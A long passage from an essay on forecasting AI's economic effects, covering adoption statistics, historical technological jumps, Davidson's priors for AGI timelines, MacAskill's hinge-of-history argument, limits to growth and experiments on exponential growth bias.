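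Narayanan and Kapoor warned against a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Those users were curious people trying a free product, and a year later the total had only doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that two months is too short to measure diffusion, but the slowdown did not last. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

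A user can be someone who asks one question a week, so these totals say little about depth of use. The survey that found 40% of adults using AI also estimated that they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The effect on output per hour is roughly

gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain in those hours

The survey's estimated gain of 0.125% to 0.875% implies that AI made people about 25% more productive in the hours they used it. If everyone used AI all day, the same formula would give a one-time gain of 25%. So even very fast diffusion of such a tool would not bring explosive growth. That would require either a much larger gain per hour or AI that works without using up anyone's hours.

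The estimate dates from before AI agents could do a day's work unaided, so both numbers on the right of the formula have probably risen. Productivity statistics do not yet show a large effect, since American output per hour is still growing at an ordinary rate. Spending is another measure of depth, because people rarely pay much for something they hardly use. Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $30 billion in spring 2026 was only about 0.03% of world output.

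Surveys of particular professions can support either side. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association, which found that most doctors used AI, but often for work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ this much because the surveys asked different groups and counted different things as use, so neither is a safe basis for inferring a trend.

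Their most striking example of shallow use is "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. This supports their claim that capable AI can go unused, but it is also evidence against expecting every such delay to last for decades, because OpenAI changed the product in a way that hardly required users to change their habits.

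The evidence so far points to fast adoption of AI and modest economic effects. This fits the precedent of electricity, but it would also fit the early stage of a faster change. The share of working hours in which people use AI and the share of jobs that firms hand over to it entirely would be better evidence of which is happening than further growth in the number of users.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

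People chose electricity and computers as cases because they already knew how those technologies had turned out. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked more systematically for technologies that had advanced abruptly. Its researchers collected suggestions, some of which they paid for, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to the strength of chess programs.

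They measured a jump by how many years it put a technology ahead of its earlier trend. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, which put it 95 years ahead. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years ahead, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and the table shows six of them.

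| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
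| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

In the AI Impacts sample, a trend had on average about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year. At that rate, a particular measure of AI has about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade, and someone who follows twenty unrelated measures has an 18% chance of seeing at least one in that time. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the rate as a loose upper limit for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately estimated that 4 technologies in 50 would turn out to have a large, robust jump, and thought even that might be too many. In comparison, 12 of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts sample had one.

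The size of a technological jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one extends the growth of earlier warships as a straight line or an exponential. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades.

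A jump on one measure also may not matter much to the economy. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. The study's two examples from AI, image recognition and computer chess, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

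The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, another of the ten events, shows how steady progress can have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles that the crossing required. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace notes that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted another such jump, which came in 1957 when missiles first had the range to cross an ocean. AI could have a similar threshold in reliability. A system that makes a serious mistake in one job out of twenty may need a person to check everything, whereas one that does so in one out of ten thousand may not. Firms might therefore stop checking suddenly, even if the error rate had fallen smoothly.

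Transformative AI would be a lasting change in the rate of growth, and changes of that kind were more common in the study than large, robust jumps. About 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point. After the invention of printing, for example, the number of books produced in western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. In 14 of the 15 trends, a sharp change coincided with a jump of some size. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress instead of a return to the old trend. But these were mostly trends in single technologies, and a faster trend in bridges or books did not multiply the growth rate of the whole economy.

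### Workers and horses

Two more precedents point in opposite directions. Machines have taken over human work for more than two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment. About two fifths of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than one in fifty do now, but most of the workers no longer needed on farms found other jobs. Engines, however, permanently replaced working horses.

The precedent is reassuring only if people can keep moving to tasks that machines do badly or expensively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, and suggest that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers now monitor machines. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that when engines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and it is much less clear what they would turn to if machines replaced that work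 too. Past automation always left people with substantial work to do, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if none were left.

The fate of horses depended on the same condition. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, at 3.25 million, long after the industrial revolution. Railways had replaced horses on long journeys, but they also brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled those goods the last few miles. Motor vehicles then did this remaining work more cheaply, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were at work. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but that wage no longer paid for its feed.

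For most of a century, anyone who argued from experience that engines created work for horses would have been right. AI could likewise raise the demand for human work for a long period, then replace that work over a shorter one. If a firm could build an AI worker for about $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, and it did a job as well as a person, few employers would keep paying a person a full salary to do it.

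Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, vote for a share of the proceeds, and prefer human teachers and nurses. These differences could protect their incomes. But replacing workers with cheap machines could still make the economy grow very fast, even if every displaced worker lived comfortably on dividends or a public income.

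## Setting a starting probability for something that has never happened

Nobody has built an AI that can replace people in almost all jobs, so forecasters have no past frequency from which to calculate the chance of one arriving. They still need a prior probability, the probability they assign before considering specific evidence such as AI test results. If AI passes many tests, the results may convince someone who started at one in ten but not someone who started at one in a million.

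### What a record of failure implies

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The past frequency is 100%, but if we had seen only three sunrises, we would have too little evidence to be certain of a fourth. For a technology that nobody has built, the past frequency is zero, and three years of failed attempts would likewise be too little evidence to forecast a probability of zero.

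Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all the possible values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m trials all fail when n have failed already, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The remaining probability is Laplace's rule for a record of pure failure:

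chance of success within the next m trials = m/(n + m + 1)

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If we count each year since then as a failed trial, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or about 12%.

With very short trials, such as days, the result approaches 10/80, or 12.5%. This is again the Lindy effect, applied to a run of failures that has lasted 70 years and has a one in eight chance of ending within the next ten. The length of a trial therefore matters little today. It mattered more in 1956, when the rule would have given a 91% chance of success within ten years if a trial lasted a year, and 99% if it lasted a month.

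Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that both figures are absurd. The researchers at Dartmouth could have known that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in that year. The rule's estimate falls only because of the failures since then, so its later estimates are too high as well. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month, when we already know that most buildings last much longer.

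### Starting from one in 300

His solution is to replace Laplace's 50% with a lower chance for the first trial, 1/N. This is equivalent to pretending that we had already seen N trials before the start, with one success and N − 1 failures. The formula becomes

chance of success within the next m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years of starting. After 70 years without success, the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 3%.

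| Chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

Past failures matter less when the starting chance is lower. Seventy failures cut Laplace's yearly chance 36-fold, but they cut a starting chance of 1/1,000 by only 7%. This weakens the common argument that AI researchers will not succeed soon because they have been failing for decades. Someone who puts the ten-year chance below 1% must have believed from the start that the task would take many centuries, and needs a reason for that belief.

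Forecasters can also disagree about how much failures should lower the estimate. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 in Davidson's usual version. A forecaster who had many closely similar projects to learn from might be more confident in the starting estimate and lower it only to 1/110. Davidson thought such confidence was unjustified for AI because nobody has a set of projects that closely resemble it.

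One could also object that the count should start long before 1956, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year since 5000 BCE equally would have cut Davidson's estimate for 2036 from about 4% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When he weighted years by economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate fell only from about 4% to about 3%.

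### Where the one in 300 came from

Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He used four reference classes to estimate the chance of AGI in the first year.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000, and 1/300 on a conservative estimate | most |
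| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

For the class he trusted most, he listed 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so he lowered his estimate to allow for them. He also used the technologies under development in 2020 to check that the estimate wasn't too optimistic. If the method gave every ambitious project a high chance, it would predict several world-changing inventions per decade, which is more than history suggests. He considered all four arguments weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

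He also considered the objection that AGI requires many separate advances, so nobody could have built it in 1957 with one lucky attempt. In a model with several necessary steps, the chance of success starts near zero and rises later. If both models give the same chance of success over the first century, they roughly agree after about 50 years, because by then only one step might remain.

That agreement disappears if we know which steps are missing. Suppose three are left, each with a 20% chance of being finished by 2036. If they are independent, the chance of finishing all three by then is only 0.8%. Independence is a strong assumption, since an advance on one problem in AI often helps with others. Still, the example shows that a little knowledge of the technology can matter more than the choice of formula.

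### Counting research and computing instead of years

A year in which a handful of people worked on AI should count less than a year in which tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as a trial. He used percentages because each further improvement tends to need more research than the last. American research overall had grown by 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11%, so a year of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

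When he counted 1% increases in the computing used for the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15%. He then gave the three ways of counting equal weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

Those figures date from March 2021. AGI in his sense has still not arrived, since models do worse than people at work that requires judgement. But the extra years of failure are very weak evidence. If he had made his 16-year forecast in 2026 instead of 2020, with each calendar year counted as one trial, six more failures would have lowered it from 4.22% to 4.16%.

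The growth in computing matters much more. In Davidson's cautious scenario, the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036, as computing becomes a hundred times cheaper and spending on a single run rises from $4.6 million to $100 million. The largest run actually grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, so most of the growth he had allowed for 16 years happened in five.

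The table applies his formula to the next ten years, starting from 1/300. It converts research and computing into "ordinary years", meaning years of progress in a field growing at the typical 4.3%. Under one of his central assumptions, each tenfold increase in computing counts as about eleven ordinary years. The research row assumes that AI research has kept growing at 11% a year.

| What counts as effort | Ordinary years so far | Ordinary years in the next ten | Chance of AGI |
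|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 3% |
| Research, growing 11% a year | 174 | 25 | 5% |
| Computing, growing 2.5-fold a year | 228 | 44 | 8% |
| Computing, growing fivefold a year | 228 | 77 | 13% |

Even someone who ignores everything AI has achieved can therefore reasonably consider AGI several times as likely to arrive in a decade of heavy investment as in a decade of ordinary research. But the computing rows are based on the assumption that progress toward AGI comes from larger training runs, and they extend a growth rate that chip production and funding may not sustain.

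Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do. In 2021 he thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Now that models complete software tasks that take people a week, the omission may make the estimates too low. He said that using such a prior when much better evidence exists is like predicting the next iPhone's release from past patterns after Apple has announced the date. The evidence about AI is far less conclusive than an announcement, but it is good enough that a forecaster in 2026 should treat these percentages only as a starting point.

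### Which past cases to count

Davidson's choice of reference classes matters more than his formula. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calls that choice, together with the adjustments for research and computing, the most important part of his framework.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A life insurance customer may be a smoker, a cyclist and a nurse, and each group has a different death rate. All the rates are correct, but they imply different risks for the same person. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability. The problem is most obvious if probabilities are frequencies, but people who treat them as degrees of belief must also decide which frequencies should guide their beliefs.

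The possible classes for AI give very different results.

| AI as a case of | Record | Chance for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| An economic revolution, counting by years | two in 12,000 years | 0.2% |
| An economic revolution, counting by doublings of output | two in 27 doublings | 3% |
| An ambitious research goal | median of 75 years to success | 6% |
| A prophecy that the world will soon be transformed | say, 100 failures and no successes | 1% |

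The figure for research goals comes from Davidson's formula with 70 failures. It is too high to the extent that his list leaves out failed projects. The prophecy figure comes from Laplace's rule, with each prophecy counted as a trial, and the hundred failed prophecies are only an illustration.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. This works for insurers, who can look up the death rate of fifty-year-old smokers. For AI, narrowing the class from inventions to computing technologies to attempts at building a general intelligence soon leaves a single case with no outcome yet.

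A better test, as with any analogy, is whether the members of a class share the causes of its outcomes. Research goals are often met because many capable people work for decades on something that is physically possible. AI has such people, and human brains show that general intelligence is possible. Most prophecies of a transformed world failed because nothing was causing the predicted change. AI forecasts belong with them only if the forecasters are making the same kind of mistake, and the record of earlier AI forecasts is better evidence on that than the record of prophecies in general.

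Forecasters who remain unsure can combine the classes, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.2% and 6% is about 3%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1%. The weights should also change as evidence comes in. If someone in 1956 had given equal weight to yearly chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the weight on 1/10 should have fallen from a third to about 7% by 2020, because that chance made success by then very likely and none had come. According to Davidson, adjusting the weights this way cuts the estimate for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

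Averaging is also wrong when two reference classes are evidence about different questions. The history of research goals is evidence about whether people will build AGI, while the history of economic revolutions is better evidence about whether a new technology, once built, will change the growth rate of the world economy. A forecaster can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them, as Davidson did for explosive growth. The rarity of economic revolutions then lowers the estimate of AGI's effects without lowering the probability that AGI is built.

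### How much evidence a surprising forecast needs

Karnofsky suggests that when people call a forecast "too wild", they usually have a reference class in mind that makes it look improbable, as when a startup founder expects to build the next Google. He thinks it is reasonable to ask what makes the new case different, and he asks how much evidence it would take to show that transformative AI is different.

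Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2060 was about 13%, or odds of roughly 1 to 7. Karnofsky put transformative AI by that date at about 50%, or even odds, so getting from Davidson's estimate to his requires a Bayes factor of about seven. For 2100, getting from 20% to Karnofsky's estimate of about two thirds requires a factor of eight.

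These requirements are moderate. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a Bayes factor of about three, so two independent trials would be enough. If the prior were one in a million instead of 13%, even odds would require a factor of a million. Karnofsky's conclusion that forecasters of transformative AI do not face an enormous burden of proof is therefore sound if one accepts priors like Davidson's, but it is not an argument against starting with a much lower prior.

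### Whether this century can be so special

One reason to start with a much lower probability is that transformative AI might make this the most important century in history, and almost no century can be that. MacAskill (2020) develops this argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, while discussing whether philanthropists should spend now or invest for later. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount directly at that time. He then asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, assuming that humanity has a vast future.

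His prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, each of us has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is still one in 100 million, and raising that to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million.

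MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction could be nearly that strong. He thinks an error in the reasoning is a much more likely explanation, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. People also tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

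The weak point is the random draw, because if the future is as long as MacAskill supposes, we already know that we live early. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion follow, a random person has about a one in ten trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion, so most of the improbability comes from being early. If the million most influential people all lived among those first 100 billion, a random member of that group would have a one in 100,000 chance of being one of them, which is still small but is ten trillion times the original figure.

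Early people may well be unusually influential, and MacAskill himself gives two reasons that he considers fairly strong. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given sum of money is a larger share of all resources than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars, and anyone can contact almost anyone else instantly. Technology is also advancing unusually fast, which makes it more likely that people will soon invent something that settles the long-run future.

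His best point is his reply that these reasons favour the next few thousand years without singling out this century. Karnofsky grants a version of it. If people have a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years, the chance of it happening in a given century averages one in 1,000. Karnofsky's own estimate that this is the most important century was 15–30%, so he needed evidence to raise the probability more than a hundredfold. He looked for it in the speed of modern growth and the short history of AI.

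Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes a different objection, that MacAskill's calculation assumes a long future, while people who call our time decisive often do so because humanity might soon die out. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the right prior is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people when Mogensen wrote, is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure. The correction matters for anyone who fears extinction, but it doesn't help someone confident that humanity will survive and flourish.

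MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Our descendants will probably know more than we do, so they should also be more influential. Mogensen points out that this trend makes us the most influential generation so far, which is the kind of claim we should distrust if we accept MacAskill's prior. The trend will also continue only if later generations can still affect the outcome. An early catastrophe, or an AI that fixed the course of the future, would prevent that however much they knew.

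The reference class problem also affects this debate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a prior that gives more weight to early people, and MacAskill objected that its results depend heavily on the reference class. MacAskill's own results change by many orders of magnitude depending on whether he compares us with everyone who will ever live or only with people in the next thousand years.

Even if MacAskill is right, his argument is about influence, not growth. AI could raise growth to 30% a year, and people born centuries later could still have more power over the long-run future. His prior counts strongly against the specific view that the first superintelligent AI will decide everything that follows, but it gives much less reason to doubt that AI could transform the economy. The agricultural and industrial revolutions transformed the economy without determining the rest of history.

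### How long present growth can last

The unusual speed of modern growth is easier to establish than the unusual influence of modern people. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would then be larger by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without moving faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. MacAskill traces the argument to Hanson. The exact growth rate barely affects the conclusion, since even at 1% a year the economy would reach the same multiple in about 16,300 years.

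Other limits may come sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would exceed the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts a thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away.

Economic value can grow without using more material, so the number of atoms does not set a strict limit on it. Some readers raised this objection to Karnofsky, pointing out that people might keep creating better music, medicine or experiences with the same atoms. He answered in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. After 8,200 more years of steady growth, a single atom would have to provide more value than everything the world produces today, and Karnofsky thinks this would require a far greater transformation of life than any in history. Someone who uses the objection to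 defend such growth can hardly also expect life to go on much as it does now.

Another common response was that a limit thousands of years away does not matter. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky explains that he tries to imagine an observer billions of years old. To that observer, today's rate of growth would seem to have only just begun, and our era would clearly be unusual. Growth of a few per cent a year has lasted about two centuries and is possible for only about 80 more, out of the millions of centuries that humanity might survive.

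The limit is much less useful for forecasting this century. If present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, it would have a 1.2% chance of ending in this one. Growth of 2% a year until 2100 would make the economy a little more than four times as large, still far below any of these limits. A forecaster can accept Karnofsky's calculation and still expect steady growth for the rest of the century.

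The calculation also doesn't show how present growth will end. Karnofsky describes three possibilities: growth could slow to a halt, a catastrophe could destroy much of the economy, or growth could accelerate and reach the limits sooner. At 100% a year, it could last about 250 years at most. Because past growth accelerated, he thinks gradual stagnation is not the most likely outcome. But that reason is based on the long-run trend, not the limit, and growth has fallen behind that trend since the 1960s.

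In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of explosive growth, but also gave at least a 25% chance that growth would slow to 1.4% a year by 2100. At that rate, the world economy would take about 50 years to double.

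## Experiments on whether people underestimate growth

The argument for rapid change ends with the claim that most people underestimate how much will change. Psychologists have tested part of this claim for fifty years and have good evidence of exponential growth bias, the tendency to guess too low even when told that a quantity is compounding. But forecasters who disagree about AI mostly disagree about whether a trend will keep compounding, and few of the experiments address that.

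### Extending a series of numbers

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people several years of a rising pollution index and asked for an intuitive guess at its later value. Often, about two thirds of participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct value.

A follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), gives an example of such a series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975. It is multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so it should reach 22,026 in 1980. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that people behave as if they used a smaller multiplier:

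perceived yearly multiplier = α × e^(βb)

Here e^b is the true multiplier, β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a correction that varies from person to person. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, someone with a β of 0.2 expects the index to rise by 22% a year instead of 172%, and to reach about 400 in 1980. People are often said to "think linearly", but this estimate is lower than a linear extrapolation, which would add the last yearly increase of 93 five more times and give 613.

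Timmers and Wagenaar then reversed the series, giving 35 students at Utrecht falling numbers such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the correct extrapolation is 3. The typical β rose to around 0.6, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. The bias therefore depends on how a trend is presented. People might find it easier to extrapolate the falling cost of a given AI task than the rising number of tasks that a dollar buys, although the two describe the same progress. Longer series do not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

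### Loans and savings

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias outside the laboratory. They used a test described in their earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*. In 1983, interviewers for a national survey asked roughly 4,000 American households to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments. People said how much they would expect to pay in total, then what interest rate that total implied.

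Someone who answered $1,200 should have given an interest rate of 35%. The buyer repays part of the loan every month, so the $200 of interest is charged on an average debt of little more than half the price. Most people gave a rate below even the 20% that comes from dividing $200 by $1,000. More than 99% of the errors were underestimates, and when the payments implied a rate of 50%, the typical person's answer was about 30 percentage points too low. Households with larger errors also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households.

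The sample is far better than a group of students, but the question is a poor test of how people understand growth. Even without compounding, $200 of interest on an average debt of about $540 is 37%, so most of the error comes from forgetting that repayments reduce the debt. Some people may also have quoted a rate they knew, since the most common answer was 18%, close to what credit cards charged at the time.

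### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether the way growth is described affects people's estimates of it. On 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19 in Switzerland, they asked 227 university students about an imaginary epidemic that starts with 974 cases. They excluded students of science and mathematics. One group read how fast cases grew each day, and the other read how long they took to double. Both groups had to estimate, without a calculator, how many people would have caught the disease after 30 days.

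| Growth as described to the students | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

Doubling times greatly reduced the bias, and at the slower speed they removed it from the median answer. More than four fifths of the students thought that most of the others would guess too low, but knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

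Economists have proposed that people's answers are a weighted average of a straight line and the true curve. A straight line that adds 26% of the original 974 cases each day reaches about 8,600. The median answer of 15,000 implies a weight of less than 1% on the true curve, while the median answer at 9% daily growth implies 15%. No single weight fits both medians, so the error increases with the growth rate by more than this model allows.

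Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by cutting growth from 26% a day to 9%. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median guess among students who saw growth rates was 8,600. This complicates the use of the bias as an argument against AI sceptics, because people who underestimate compounding also underestimate how much a slowdown would change the outcome, and believers in rapid progress may be as prone to that error as anyone.

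### Trends that speed up

All these experiments keep the growth rate fixed, but explosive growth requires the rate to rise. The closest study to that case, *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024), looked at how people revise a forecast after an unexpected event. For instance, an unforeseen rise in carbon emissions could speed up global warming, and an unforeseen cut could slow it. Ostinelli and Luna found that people allow too little for how much a trend can accelerate, compared with how much it can slow down. They attribute this to a naive understanding of physics, in which people think of a trend like a moving object with momentum.

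If people underestimate technological growth in the same way, those who learn that AI has begun to do its own research may raise their forecasts too little. But the finding gives no reason to think that AI is likely to begin doing its own research, which is what sceptics about automated research doubt.

### Meikle's experiments on AI

Nathan Meikle, now a business professor at the University of Kansas, tested the claim directly on AI. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle 2018) reports six studies of Americans recruited online. For the first, in 2017, he asked 213 people to estimate when computers would first manage various tasks, or had already managed them. The typical participant thought a computer would first beat a professional at poker in 2020, but one had already done so earlier in 2017. The typical answer for identifying types of cancer was 2030, while Meikle dates that achievement to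 2016.

These people had not followed the news about AI, which is different from misjudging a growth rate. Some may also have had a stricter standard in mind. The 2016 cancer result came from IBM's Watson, which had mostly suggested the same treatments as doctors. But some of their forecasts for harder tasks do look too slow. Their median forecast for when AI would write programs comparable to human-written ones was 2030, and AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code.

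In the second study, Meikle asked each of 388 people either when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, or when a computer would pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation. He expected the public to give later dates than AI experts had in earlier surveys, but the results went against this hypothesis. The table shows the answers about jobs.

| Chance that such machines exist | Experts' median date | Public's median date |
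|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2021 |
| 50% | 2045 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2055 |

The public expected such machines sooner than the experts did at every level of confidence. It also gave an earlier date for an even chance of success on the conversation test, 2030 against the experts' 2040. This shows that people can guess badly at compound interest and still expect AI to advance quickly. It does not show that the public was right, because the experts had answered several years earlier and could have been wrong themselves. In another of Meikle's studies, 92% of people underestimated what $1 would become at 100% a year for 20 years, which is about $1 million. At 10% a year, which is still faster than world output grows, only 61% guessed too low, a share barely distinguishable from chance.

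Meikle's best-known finding is that people resist the unwelcome implications of growth rates they chose themselves. He asked 802 people how the intelligence of computers compared with that of humans, and by what percentage it rose each year. He then calculated what their answers implied. For example, if someone thought that humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year, it followed that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Participants rated their agreement with this kind of conclusion from 1 to 7. Half of the sample answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

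Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the gap widened to 4.31 against 4.89. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. The effect is real but small, and both averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject the conclusion about humans. Doubting it was not irrational either, because a person can think computers improve by 50% a year without expecting them to do so for half a century. That doubt applies equally to chimpanzees, so it cannot explain the gap. But another possible explanation is that people think it is harder for a machine to surpass a human than a chimpanzee, whatever they would prefer.

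Another of the studies supports the role of preferences more clearly. Meikle gave 639 people forecasts such as computers doing most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 among people who read only the forecast, 4.15 among those who also read that it would free people to pursue their passions, and 3.66 among those who also read that it would cause mass unemployment. A forecast with an added consequence is always less likely than the forecast alone, but only the unpleasant addition lowered agreement. Meikle's last study, with 909 people, tested whether unpleasant outcomes also make exponential growth bias worse, and found no significant effect.

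A later article by Meikle and Bonner, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), makes the case with two experiments. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* summarises them and quotes Meikle on a penny that doubles 64 times. It gives the result as "more than 184 billion dollars", but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

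### When people overestimate AI

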